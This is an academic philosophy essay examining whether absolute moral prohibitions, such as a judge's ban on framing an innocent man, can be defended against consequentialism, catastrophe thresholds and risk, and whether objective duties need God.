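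Some philosophers keep the principle that people should produce the best outcome, but they count the act itself as part of its outcome, so the act can make the outcome better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with the theory that an act is right if it accords with God's will, and that God wants people to keep the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can reach the same verdicts without mentioning God by ranking outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below those in which the agent does not.

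To forbid the hanging, the judge's ranking must give special weight to the judge's own murders. If murder is equally bad whoever commits it, ten murders by rioters are worse than one by the judge, and treating murder as even worse only strengthens the case for the hanging. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes an absolute ban on lying in this way, with each person assigning infinite disvalue to their own lies. The philosopher James Dreier, whom Brown quotes, gives violations of an absolute constraint "lexically prior" weight. This works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The judge would compare outcomes first by the number of murders the judge commits, and consider other people's lives only to break a tie.

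Even under this ranking, the judge would be required to commit one murder today if that were the only way to avoid committing two tomorrow. An absolute prohibition forbids today's murder too, so to match it, the ranking must also give priority to what the judge does now.

Brown, who begins with the example of a judge convicting an innocent man to avert a riot, doubts that such a theory is still consequentialist. Brown defines a consequentialist theory as one that has a single ranking of possible worlds and counts an act as right exactly when no available alternative would lead to a better world. Brown proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

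- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A), so what someone may choose from a set of worlds does not depend on who is choosing.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty, so there is always something a person may do.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is wrong in every situation where x is also available.

The ban on murder violates agent neutrality. Suppose that, of the judge and a rioter, only the judge commits a murder in one world and only the rioter does in another. If each had to choose between these worlds, the ban would require each to choose the world where the other commits the murder. No single ranking could support both choices, because it would have to put each world above the other.

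One reply is that the judge and the rioter both aim to avoid committing murder, just as two runners both aim to win a race. Brown answers that each person would then have a different good to maximise. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard argues against Brown that such constraints are consistent with a theory on which value is the same for everyone.

Absolutist theories whose prohibitions can conflict also violate the second condition, because they sometimes leave a person with no permissible act. Dreier considers such theories implausible anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Peterson has suggested that consequentialists could accommodate them with a circular ranking, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Every option would then be worse than some other option. Brown's definition excludes circular rankings, but the judge's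 case doesn't require one, because the judge can always refuse.

A more basic objection is that the ranking gets the explanation backwards. Ross thought that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because breaking promises is wrong. Similarly, if the wrongness of the hanging is the only reason the judge should prefer ten murders by other people to committing one, the ranking does not explain why the hanging is wrong. If the reason is instead that the judge wants clean hands, the ranking seems selfish.

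Defenders can reply that the judge owes the prisoner respect as an end in himself, and should therefore prefer an outcome in which the judge does not use him. This is a better reason for the ranking, but it comes from Kant, so it gives someone who was not convinced by Kant no new reason to protect the prisoner.

### Berkeley's rules without exceptions

Nearly three centuries before Hooker, Berkeley's *Passive Obedience* also derived moral rules from general well-being, but it allowed no exceptions to the prohibitions among them. Berkeley wanted to persuade students at Trinity College Dublin that subjects must never rebel, and he promised to argue from reason rather than scripture. He reasoned that God is perfectly good and lacks nothing, so God must want what is good for other beings. Nobody can deserve special favour for obeying moral laws before any exist, so God must want the well-being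 of all people, in all nations and ages.

Berkeley thought God wants people to follow fixed rules that would promote everyone's well-being if everyone kept them. He thought that telling people to do whatever seemed best on each occasion would fail because even the wisest cannot calculate all the effects of an act. Nobody could judge anyone else's conduct either, since each man's rule would be "buried in his own breast" and even a perjurer might have had a good reason. Duties to act can conflict, so they leave room for judgment, but people can obey all the prohibitions at once by not acting.

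Berkeley thought allowing exceptions whenever the public good seemed to require them would leave people to their own judgment again. He compared moral laws to gravity, which God would not suspend to save a prince who fell off a cliff, even if a whole kingdom depended on the prince. He admitted that perjury might free a nation from a ruinous agreement, but held that it would still be wrong. A judge who framed the prisoner would presumably be guilty too, however many people it saved. Berkeley believed that if good people suffered because they kept the rules while the wicked broke them, God would put things right in another life.

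Berkeley allowed people to define a rule more precisely. He took "Do not kill" to mean "do not murder", so it does not apply to soldiers in battle, and he held that the duty of obedience does not extend to usurpers. But once people know what a rule forbids, he thought, no consequence can make the forbidden act permissible.

Berkeley held that a moral rule made for the public good binds people even when keeping it harms the public. He argued that a rule is a law because God decrees it, and that its usefulness shows people what God has decreed but does not by itself make it a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes Berkeley's distinction between framing a rule for the good of mankind and acting on that rule, and lists Hooker among later writers in the rule-consequentialist tradition.

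Rickless (2016), in *The Nature, Grounds, and Limits of Berkeley's Argument for Passive Obedience*, interprets Berkeley differently, as holding that the right act is the one that achieves general well-being and that rules are the best method of finding it. This would make Berkeley's view similar to Hare's. But the reading is hard to reconcile with Berkeley's claim that it is bad reasoning to conclude that an act is lawful because it does much good and no harm in a particular case. Rickless's account of why God's decree binds people is more convincing. It appeals to gratitude, as Stern's defence of Anscombe does.

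A rule can be useful even if no legislator has decreed it. If everyone would be better off with a rule that judges never frame the innocent, somebody has a reason to enact it. It doesn't follow that a particular judge has a reason to keep the rule when ten people will die if he does. A parliament could enact it, but the judge could still ask whether to break the law. Hooker does not need a legislator, because he argues that his theory fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do. But many people's convictions include an exception for disasters, so this argument also supports his disaster clause.

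Berkeley's argument is incomplete even if God exists. It may show that God would not let people break rules whenever they thought it useful, but it does not rule out a narrow exception for catastrophes, and neither does Geach's very similar reasoning.

### Williams on Jim and the unthinkable

Hooker's disaster clause requires people to compare extreme cases. Williams warned, in a passage Moreland quotes, that this habit spreads to ordinary cases. A judge who accepts that a million deaths would justify the hanging has to consider whether a thousand would, and ten differs from a thousand only in degree. Williams also thought that some people find certain acts unthinkable and would consider it dishonourable even to weigh them up. Consequentialists will weigh any act, and he remarked that they would have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring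 seven million and one.

A consequentialist can accept this warning as a claim about psychology. If comparing disasters makes judges too willing to kill, that is a reason to train them not to compare disasters. Hare's theory could easily include this advice. But somebody must compare the results to know that the training is worthwhile, and for that person the hanging is not unthinkable. The consequentialist can add that refusing to think about a disaster does not prevent it.

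Williams used the case of Jim, who can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, to criticise what he called negative responsibility, the idea that Jim is responsible for a worse outcome if he knows that refusing will lead to it. Williams accepted that the captives' relatives could truthfully tell Jim that he could have prevented the deaths. But Jim's refusal would not make Pedro, the man who would do the shooting, kill anyone. If the captain said that Jim had left him no alternative, he would be lying. Williams thought it misleading to treat the killings as something Jim does through Pedro, because Pedro has intentions of his own. The rioters in the judge's case also have their own intentions.

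Consequentialists often reply that Jim's refusal would be squeamish and self-indulgent, since he would be sparing his own feelings instead of saving nineteen lives. Williams answered that Jim's revulsion expresses his belief that shooting the captive is wrong. Jim could treat it as merely an unpleasant feeling only if he already saw the situation as a utilitarian does. Williams thought that people who saw all their moral feelings this way would lose their integrity, because those feelings are part of how they understand what they can and cannot live with.

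This is a good answer to the charge of squeamishness, but it doesn't show that Jim's belief is true. A consequentialist can drop the charge and ask why it is worse for Jim to shoot one captive than for Pedro to shoot twenty. Williams answers that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, but this responsibility may have limits. Part of his complaint was that utilitarians find it obvious that Jim should shoot. He did not say that Jim must refuse, or that the captives were none of Jim's business. Someone who thinks Jim should shoot can still oppose the hanging, because Jim's victim will die whatever Jim does, while the prisoner will live if the judge refuses.

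### When a consequentialist rule would be absolute

Rules of thumb and Hare's principles can be very strong, but they cannot be absolute, because the outcome still determines whether it is right to break them. If framing an innocent person never led to the best outcome, judges would never be right to do it, but only because of how the world happened to be.

Hooker's theory would produce an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent if the best code had no disaster clause for it. The best code would leave that clause out if people who had internalised it would misuse it so often that it did more harm than good. That is possible, since governments often exaggerate emergencies. However, one case in which an execution saved millions of people could outweigh a great many abuses. The prohibition would also depend on what people are like, so a generation better at recognising real disasters might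 have a different code. Until then, the judge would have to refuse to execute an innocent person, whatever the consequences in that case.

A consequentialist can also forbid the hanging absolutely by ranking any outcome in which the judge commits a murder now below every alternative. Impartial concern for well-being does not lead to this ranking, so a consequentialist who adopts it needs some other reason to think that the judge must never hang the prisoner. That reason would support the prohibition even without the ranking.

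## Whether a prohibition can hold under catastrophe and risk

The judge's refusal to hang the prisoner becomes harder to defend as more lives depend on it, whatever the reason for refusing. Suppose the rioters have seized a dam and will drown a million people, not ten, unless the judge hangs the prisoner. An absolutist must still tell the judge to refuse, whether the prohibition comes from God, from reason or from an account of the virtues.

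### Thresholds

Many deontologists will not follow the absolutist this far. In one of Johnson's cases, it seems wrong for Leona to kill a healthy person to save five dying patients. In another, it seems implausible that Janik must not kill one bystander to save millions. Threshold deontologists accept both judgments. The legal philosopher Michael Moore called himself one in 1989. According to Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore thought that killing may even be obligatory past the threshold, and that the threshold is easier to reach when the act averts something horrible than when it merely makes people very well off.

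According to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a book of essays on Alexander's work, Alexander considers such thresholds "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary", because deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples. Part of the difficulty is that any exact number seems arbitrary. If a thousand lives justify the hanging, it is hard to see why 999 do not. A judge who found 999 people in danger could apparently make the hanging permissible by sending one more person into the valley. Threshold deontologists can reply that the boundary is vague, as Woollard says of the disaster clause in Hooker's theory. Some cases can still be clearly past a vague boundary, just as Everest is clearly a mountain even though nobody knows the exact height at which a hill becomes one.

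It is also unclear why consequences should suddenly matter in a theory that seemed to ignore them. The 2018 chapter suggests that the more stringent obligation prevails on both sides of the threshold. On this view, the duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to save ten people but less stringent than the duty to save a million, and the threshold is the point where the duty to save becomes more stringent. A thesis by Cook objects that someone who thinks this way is a pluralist, not a moderate deontologist, but that is mostly a dispute about labels.

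The answer suits Ross, who already weighed duties against each other, much better than it suits Kant. If hanging the prisoner is wrong because it uses him merely as a means, it uses him just as much when a million people benefit, so a Kantian needs some further reason for the number of people to matter.

### Supreme emergency

The best-known real example comes from the Second World War. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a country may override the ban on attacking civilians only in a "supreme emergency," a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and of an extreme kind, such as a Nazi victory. Walzer thought Britain might have faced such an emergency when it first decided to bomb German cities, but not in the later years of the war, when the bombing killed most of its victims.

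Rawls accepted a similar exemption in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that Nazism threatened civilized life everywhere and that the future of constitutional democracy was at stake. He did not think the atomic bombings of Japan met this standard.

O'Brien, in another essay for Public Discourse, thinks this argument is powerful if nobody may appeal to God. Early in the war, Churchill could reasonably have believed that he must either kill some innocent Germans or let the Nazis kill countless innocent people elsewhere. Tollefsen argues that people can obey every absolute prohibition by refraining. O'Brien replies that a tragic dilemma needs only one prohibition and an ordinary duty that has become desperately important, such as a leader's duty to protect the country. He thinks the way to refute Rawls is to show that providence orders the universe, because tragic dilemmas would then be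 either merely apparent or the result of earlier wrongdoing.

Earlier wrongdoing does not explain Churchill's dilemma very well, since he had spent much of the 1930s warning against Hitler. O'Brien therefore has to say that the dilemma was only apparent, which takes him back to Geach's claim that disobeying God cannot secure any good. He also calls Rawls's assumptions atheistic, but Rawls left God out because he thought leaders should not base policy on religious beliefs that many citizens reject, and a devout prime minister could agree.

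A secular absolutist can also refuse the exemption. Kant said that people must not give up justice even to save a whole nation. Unlike a believer, a secular absolutist who refuses has to accept the catastrophe as a loss that nothing will make good. That is very hard to accept, but the position is coherent.

People may also seldom have to choose between keeping the prohibition and preventing a catastrophe. Reid doubts whether torture would stop a bomb, and Fried's essay *Heaven* adds that the interrogator must have the right person and no other way to stop it. The authorities must also be able to confine torture to this one case, and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that legalising it would corrupt the law. These are good reasons never to give officials the power to torture, but they support an absolute legal ban better than an absolute moral one.

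### One killing to prevent five

Absolutists and threshold deontologists share another problem, which arises even when few people are at stake. Suppose judges in five neighbouring towns are each about to frame an innocent person, and this judge can stop them only by framing the prisoner. If framing the innocent is so terrible, it seems there should be as little of it as possible. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) how it can be rational to forbid an act when performing it would result in fewer acts of the same kind. In a thesis on this problem, Bruns (2021) calls it the paradox of deontology.

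Like Nagel, deontologists can answer that a constraint is a rule for each person to obey, not a goal for everyone to promote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one family of theories that explains this by treating morality as intensely personal. On these views, each of us has to keep our own agency free of evil, and we are not responsible in the same way for what other people do with theirs. Some of these theories focus on what people intend, others on what they cause, and others on both.

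This explanation is incomplete, because constraints also forbid people to do wrong now to avoid doing more wrong themselves later. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney gives the example of a lie that would save you from telling five equally wrong lies. If your task were to do as little wrong as possible, you should tell the lie, but deontologists typically say you should not.

People also don't usually think that a constraint concerns only the person who might break it. Philosophy, et cetera's *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* quotes the philosopher Kieran Setiya's view that if you should not harm one person to benefit others, you should not want anyone else to do so either. If the judge's duty concerned only the judge's own actions, a bystander could rightly hope for the hanging. The post describes such a bystander at the footbridge, shouting "Push! Push! Push!" to the person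 standing next to the stranger.

The philosopher Frances Kamm instead looks for the explanation in the victim's status. If a judge were permitted to frame one person to stop other judges from framing five, everyone would have the status of someone who may be framed to prevent enough other framings. If this is not permitted, all six potential victims have a higher status, which the five keep even when the other judges wrong them. This explains why the prisoner's protection does not compete with that of the five. But a critic can point to another kind of status, that of someone whom others must rescue by almost any means, and the five would have more of it if the judge framed the prisoner. Kamm still has to show why the first kind of status matters more.

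Scheffler assumes that the reason not to frame people must be a reason to minimise framing. Deontologists can deny this, so his question does not expose a contradiction. But their replies show at most why preventing five similar wrongs is not enough to justify one, and an absolutist needs to say that preventing five million would not be enough either.

### The skiers

So far, the judge has known that the prisoner is innocent. Most judges have to decide without such knowledge, as do soldiers and police officers. Jackson and Smith (2006) raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their case, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting the skier. Your moral theory permits you to kill someone who is deliberately attacking others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers them by accident. You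 don't know whether the skier is acting deliberately.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three ways an absolutist could respond.

- The prohibition applies whenever there is any chance that the act is of the forbidden kind. This would rule out almost everything. If breaking a promise were absolutely wrong, you could hardly leave the house, because anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten.
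- The prohibition applies only when it is certain that the act is of the forbidden kind. Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply.
- The prohibition applies when the probability passes some threshold.

The third option is the natural one, but it leads to strange results when people take more than one risk. Suppose you may shoot only if you are at least 95% sure that you are not killing an innocent person. Two skiers on different slopes each threaten a different group of ten people, and each skier has an independent 96% chance of being guilty. Each shot meets the threshold. But the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so if you shoot both, there is a nearly 8% chance that you will kill at least one innocent person. The rule therefore seems to allow each shot separately but forbid taking both.

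You could say that each shot needs its own justification and that the pair doesn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes Jackson and Smith's answer, in which you can hit both skiers with a single bullet. The rule then forbids the shot, although it would have let you kill the same two people with two bullets.

Some absolutists would not accept the skier example. Huemer notes that Anscombe and Donagan thought it is sometimes permissible to kill innocent people who endanger others. He therefore prefers the example of Anscombe's rule against knowingly punishing the innocent. Suppose a judge may never run more than a 5% risk of doing so, and the courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 20,000. If they convicted a million people with the chance of innocence just under that threshold, they would still expect to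 punish about fifty innocent people. If the 5% limit applied to the whole series of trials, a large society could hardly have criminal courts. If it applied to each jury's record, a jury that had convicted someone on weaker evidence would need stronger evidence the next time, which is absurd.

Absolutists who forbid only intentional killing may hope to avoid the problem of risk, because people seem to know their own intentions. Huemer imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot denies intending to kill innocent people, since the plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. Nobody who believes in the prohibition would accept this excuse. They would say the pilot violated it by intending to kill people while having good reason to think they were innocent. But then they have to say how good the reason must be, and they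 face Huemer's three options again.

### What each person can object to

In 2008 Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. Each skier can demand that you be 95% sure of their guilt before you shoot, and you are. Neither can complain that you have also taken a risk with somebody else. On this view you may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two. It also explains how criminal courts can be permissible even though they are almost certain to punish somebody innocent, since they need not impose a high risk on any particular innocent person.

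The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the problem returns when two separate risks threaten the same person. Huemer also shows that the view can favour spreading a danger over huge numbers of people. In his example, a soldier can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save far more lives than it took. Shooting the enemy leader's brother carries a 10.1% chance of killing an innocent man. Bombing a building carries a 10% chance of killing 500 innocent people. Letting a computer destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, is certain to kill a million civilians.

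If nobody may face a risk above 10%, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city picked by the computer, because each civilian has only a 10% chance of living in that city. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch could add a rule against acts that are certain to kill so many people. But that rule would have to consider the total harm as well as each person's complaint, and their answer to the skiers case depended on ignoring the total.

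### Tarsney's threshold and the thousand buttons

Any probability threshold also seems arbitrary. Tarsney asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be acceptable if a 28% chance is not. Alexander's complaint about thresholds for the number of lives at stake therefore applies to absolutists too, since they need a threshold for probability.

Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance, a very weak principle of rational choice. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you have a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. You would enjoy the game more, but keeping a promise is better than any enjoyment and breaking one is worse than any boredom. If there is a 50% chance that you promised, the options compare as follows.

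| Chance of a result at least as good as | Painting | The game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |
| Painting when you hadn't promised | 100% | 50% |
| Seeing the game when you hadn't promised | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so you should paint. If the chance that you promised falls to 49%, painting no longer dominates, because going to the game becomes slightly more likely to turn out at least as well as an innocent afternoon there. In simple cases the threshold is therefore 50%, which follows from this comparison rather than from an arbitrary choice.

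Tarsney admits that this standard is far too lenient for a judge, who should not convict a defendant with a 49% chance of being innocent. The standard is only a minimum, and absolutists can add stricter rules for serious wrongs. But they would then have to explain where those rules come from, so they would again face the charge of arbitrariness in the cases that matter most.

Tarsney answers the puzzle about the two skiers by assessing each choice separately, not in combination. If you can shoot either skier alone, you face two choices, even if you carry them out with one bullet. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you face one choice, and the shot may be wrong. Tarsney concedes that it is extremely counterintuitive for this difference to matter, but thinks absolutists must accept something at least this odd because of the following chain of cases.

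1. Someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people.
2. A thousand people may each do this independently, with different targets and different people to save.
3. One person may do it a thousand times over a lifetime.
4. That person may do it all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. They may use a master button that has the same effect as pressing all the others.
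6. They may press the master button even if there are no other buttons, so that they face only one choice.
7. They may press it even if exactly ten of the thousand targets are certain to be innocent.
8. They may press it even if they know the names of those ten.

By the last step, someone is knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000. Tarsney would stop at the sixth step, where a thousand choices become one, but the last step may be a better place to stop. Until the agent learns who the innocent people are, the agent has strong evidence of guilt against every target and can offer it to each of them as a justification. Afterwards, the agent has no justification to offer the ten. Tarsney objects that agents could then kill innocent people as long as they avoided finding out who they were. The objection is serious, though an absolutist could also forbid deliberate ignorance. Courts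 similarly accept that some convictions will be mistaken but may not convict a defendant they know to be innocent.

### Limits on the value of saving lives

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach uses formal proofs to determine which kinds of absolutism can handle risk. An adequate theory should allow some risky acts, forbid some acts that are not certain to be wrong, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. When someone must choose between two equally good acts, it should also require the less wrongful one. A theory that judges each act without comparing it with the alternatives cannot do all this. For example, if someone must run either a 60% or a 90% risk of killing an innocent person, a rule against any risk above 5% forbids both options equally.

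Absolutists can meet the conditions if they compare options. One way is to minimise the risk of wrongdoing first and consider other goods only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this implausibly fanatical, because the tiniest difference in risk would outweigh any number of lives. Ignoring very small risks would help, but then someone has to decide how to count them, since a thousand risks that are each small enough to ignore may together be large. Barrington (2022) examines such difficulties in *Deontological decision theory*.

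The more promising way is to put a limit on how much good consequences can count. The encyclopedia's example gives killing an innocent person a value of −1,000, while the value of saving lives can approach 100 but never exceed it. To see how this works, suppose that saving n lives is worth

100n / (n + 1,000)

Saving a thousand people is then worth 50, which is just enough to justify a 5% risk of killing an innocent person (0.05 × 1,000 = 50). No number of lives can justify a 10% risk, so nobody may knowingly hang the prisoner, even to save a million people. The prohibition is absolute, but people can still take small risks for good reasons.

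But saving a million people is worth 99.90 on this scale and saving ten million is worth 99.99, so the extra nine million lives add less than the first life does. Criminal courts are again a problem. If a legal system will punish fifty innocent people, and each of those punishments is worth −1,000, the total of −50,000 far outweighs any good the system could do. An absolutist could judge each trial separately, but would then have to explain why nobody may assess the system as a whole.

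Lee-Stronach defends the limit by arguing that the value of doing good depends on how people do it. Kant thought happiness is good only if the person has a good will, and similarly a benefit may lose much of its moral value if someone achieves it by torturing a child. This is a plausible reason to discount benefits that come from wrongdoing, but it does not explain why the ten-millionth life should count so much less than the first. *Axiological absolutism and risk* also uses expected utility theory to defend the view that saving a life outweighs preventing any number of mild headaches. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, reply that limiting the value of such minor things causes many problems. Limiting the value of lives is even harder to accept than limiting the value of minor things.

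Threshold deontologists can handle risk more easily. Huemer suggests giving each moral reason a finite weight and multiplying it by the probability that it applies. If it takes a hundred lives to justify killing one innocent person, it takes four to justify a 4% risk of doing so. You may then shoot either skier to save ten people, and you may shoot both to save twenty. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, also looks for an alternative to weighing constraints by probability. One reason to want an alternative is that recklessly endangering someone can wrong them even if no harm results, so the wrong is not just a small fraction of the wrong of killing. Still, the skier case gives absolutists a reason to consider finite weights, even apart from catastrophes.

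### What a believer would still not know

If Geach is right about providence, a million deaths give a believer no more reason to hang the prisoner than ten do. Providence also makes Scheffler's paradox less troubling, because a judge who trusts God to govern the world need not take responsibility for how many injustices other judges commit. Someone could still ask why God would forbid one framing that would prevent five others, and a believer would probably have to answer as Kamm does, by describing what each victim is owed.

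The problem of risk is different because God knows whether the skier is guilty, but the person with the rifle does not. A commandment against killing the innocent does not identify the innocent, and the belief that God governs events does not settle how sure someone must be before shooting. A believer could trust God to put honest mistakes right, but could equally trust God to protect the people below the avalanche if no one shoots, so this trust gives no reason to require 95% certainty of guilt rather than 50%. A believer could also refuse to take any risk of harming the innocent and leave criminals to God, but that would mean giving up courts, which most religious traditions have had.

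Jewish law addresses this problem directly. Deuteronomy requires two or three witnesses for a death sentence. The twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides held that judges may not execute someone on circumstantial evidence, however strong, and that it is better to acquit a thousand guilty people than to put one innocent person to death. He feared that if judges accepted very strong circumstantial evidence, they would go on to accept slightly weaker evidence, until they were executing people on mere suspicion. A court that follows this strict rule may still kill an innocent person, because witnesses can lie or make mistakes.

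Believers may also be unsure what God's law forbids. In the seventeenth century, Catholic theologians disagreed about how to act when in doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Jansenists, a strict movement within the Church, told people to avoid anything with even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits were more permissive. Tarsney notes that another Catholic position, probabiliorism, allowed a morally risky act only if it was more likely to be permissible than not, which is close to Tarsney's own threshold of 50%.

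Secular philosophers now ask the same question about competing moral theories. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025) criticises several formal rules for people who don't know which theory is true, including following whichever theory they favour. It recommends that they deliberate about how their judgments fit together. A judge who is sure that God forbids punishing the innocent could skip that deliberation, but would still have to decide whether to believe the witnesses.

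## How deontologists defend objective duties without God

A judge who doesn't believe in God cannot say that a divine command forbids hanging the prisoner. Craig, the divine command theorist, argues from two premises that without God nothing really forbids it.

1. If God does not exist, there are no objective moral values or duties.
2. There are objective moral values and duties.

If both are true, God exists. Many atheists accept the second premise, so the dispute is mainly about the first. In support of it, Craig argues that without God, human beings would be accidental products of evolution, with no special claim to matter more than other animals. In his view, their moral feelings would be habits that helped their ancestors live in groups, and nobody would have the authority to require or forbid anything. A judge who framed an innocent person would be defying a custom, as people with bad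 table manners do.

General remarks about how badly atheism and morality fit together cannot establish that objective morality requires God. Moral Apologetics' *Is God Necessary for Morality?* points out that a full case would have to examine every atheistic explanation of objective morality and show that it fails. A secular philosopher can therefore answer the argument with a single explanation that works.

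Craig, quoted in Tooley's *Is Ethics Without God Possible?* (2025), says that something is objectively good or evil if it is so "independently of whether anybody believes it". For example, the Holocaust was evil even though the Nazis who carried it out thought it was good. This definition doesn't rule out exceptions to moral rules. It also allows moral truth to depend on a mind in some other way, as it must if Craig is to base values on God's nature. Harrison, in *Why Ethics Requires a God and Is Safer from Evolutionary Debunking Threats* (2025), identifies moral reasons with a god's attitudes, and calls this a form of subjectivism even though the attitudes are not ours. To meet Craig's definition, a secular theory has to explain how everyone could agree on a moral question and still be wrong.

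### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard tried to show in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who values anything must value humanity. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer by appealing to how they see themselves, for example as a parent, a doctor or a citizen. A parent has a reason to go to their child's school play, but a passer-by doesn't have that reason.

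People can give up most of these identities, but as long as they act for reasons, they will always need some identity to act on. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who treats an identity as a source of reasons must also value this human capacity to act on an identity. She then argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so nobody can treat their own humanity as a source of reasons while denying that other people's humanity is one too.

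Philosophers call this kind of theory constructivism because it holds that moral truths follow from the standpoint of people who have to decide what to do, and do not exist apart from that standpoint. People can still be wrong about these truths. Slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, because their approval would not change what their own values committed them to. Constructivism therefore satisfies Craig's definition. In *How the Trinitarian God of Christianity Provides the Best Explanation*, Adam Lloyd Johnson (2025) nevertheless distinguishes it from moral realism, which holds that moral truth is independent of every real or hypothetical perspective.

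The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso who lived by a code of strength and honour, and cared nothing for humanity, would feel bound by his code in the way Korsgaard describes. Korsgaard replied that the code does give him obligations, but that he has a deeper obligation to give it up. Her reply depends on the step from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone else's. That step is the weakest part of her argument, because the Mafioso can understand his victim's plea without treating it as a reason to stop.

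Kaufman (2025), in *Is Ethics Possible Without God?*, raises a different objection to Kantian theories. Kaufman grants that it is irrational to favour yourself arbitrarily, but asks why anyone should care about being rational. From a Darwinian point of view, reason is a tool, like echolocation in bats. Kaufman gives the example of Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the US Senate, who refused to fill a Supreme Court seat in 2016 because an election was coming, then insisted on filling one much closer to the election in 2020. This was unprincipled, but it served his goals, so it was rational on a purely instrumental view of reason.

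A constructivist can answer that the origin of a faculty doesn't determine what people can discover with it. People may have evolved the ability to count because it was useful, but seven and five make twelve whether or not that is useful. A constructivist can add that anyone who asks for a reason to be rational already assumes that reasons matter. These answers support the authority of reason, but they do not prove that reason requires concern for strangers.

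### Scanlon and where reasons come from

Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. It can also serve as an account of moral truth, and it doesn't require anyone to have made an agreement. A slave-owning society could be mistaken about slavery because it ignored the reasons slaves had to object.

Critics object that people reject principles that allow torture because torture is wrong, so Scanlon can't explain why it is wrong by saying that people can reject those principles. Scanlon can reply that victims object to the pain and the helplessness, and that neither objection assumes torture is wrong. On his view, torture is wrong because these objections are stronger than anyone's objection to forbidding it.

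That reply avoids circularity, but it depends on facts about reasons, such as the fact that pain is a reason to object. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon argued that such facts, like mathematical truths, need no further support from the physical world or from God. His contractualism therefore explains wrongness in terms of reasons that it leaves unexplained.

Harrison thinks only a god could explain reasons for acts and beliefs. Many philosophers, including Scanlon, describe a reason as something that counts in favour of an act or belief. Harrison argues that only minds can favour anything, and that all reasons come from one mind, called Reason. This mind has enough influence over us to count as a god, though it need not be all-powerful or perfectly good. On this view, it makes no sense to ask why we should obey Reason, because that would be asking what reason we have to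 do what we have reason to do.

The weak point is the claim that only minds can favour things. Muddy footprints in a flower bed favour the theory that a burglar came through the garden, although footprints have no attitudes. Harrison says there is no evidence that "favour" has a second meaning, but this seems to be an example of one. The footprints are good evidence because burglars leave footprints, whether or not Reason also wants us to believe the theory.

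### Moral facts that nothing explains

Non-natural realists believe there are moral facts that science could not discover and that do not depend on anyone's standpoint. David Enoch defends this view in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). If you want to play tennis and your friend wants to see a film, you should give both preferences equal weight and perhaps toss a coin. But you should not toss a coin if your friend wants to torture a dog and you object. Enoch thinks this difference would be hard to justify if moral judgments merely expressed preferences.

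Wielenberg holds that some moral facts are basic. He thinks pain is necessarily bad, for example, and that nothing further explains why. To him, asking where such facts come from is as misguided as asking where God comes from. The blog post *Groundless Morals* defends a similar view against Craig, arguing that pain is bad because of a relationship between painfulness and badness, which people can grasp by thinking about both. It compares asking how morality can be objective without God to asking how physics can be objective without God.

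Theists reply that moral facts would be very strange in an otherwise physical universe. The atheist philosopher J. L. Mackie agreed. In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), which Kaufman quotes, he conceded that if there were objective values, their oddness would be some evidence for a god who created them. Mackie avoided this conclusion by denying that objective values exist. Kaufman considers Enoch's position an unstable compromise, because it gives moral values authority over people but no role in producing the world. Kaufman proposes a transcendent Good, like Plato's, rather than a divine command theory. This Good creates and sustains the world but need not be a person.

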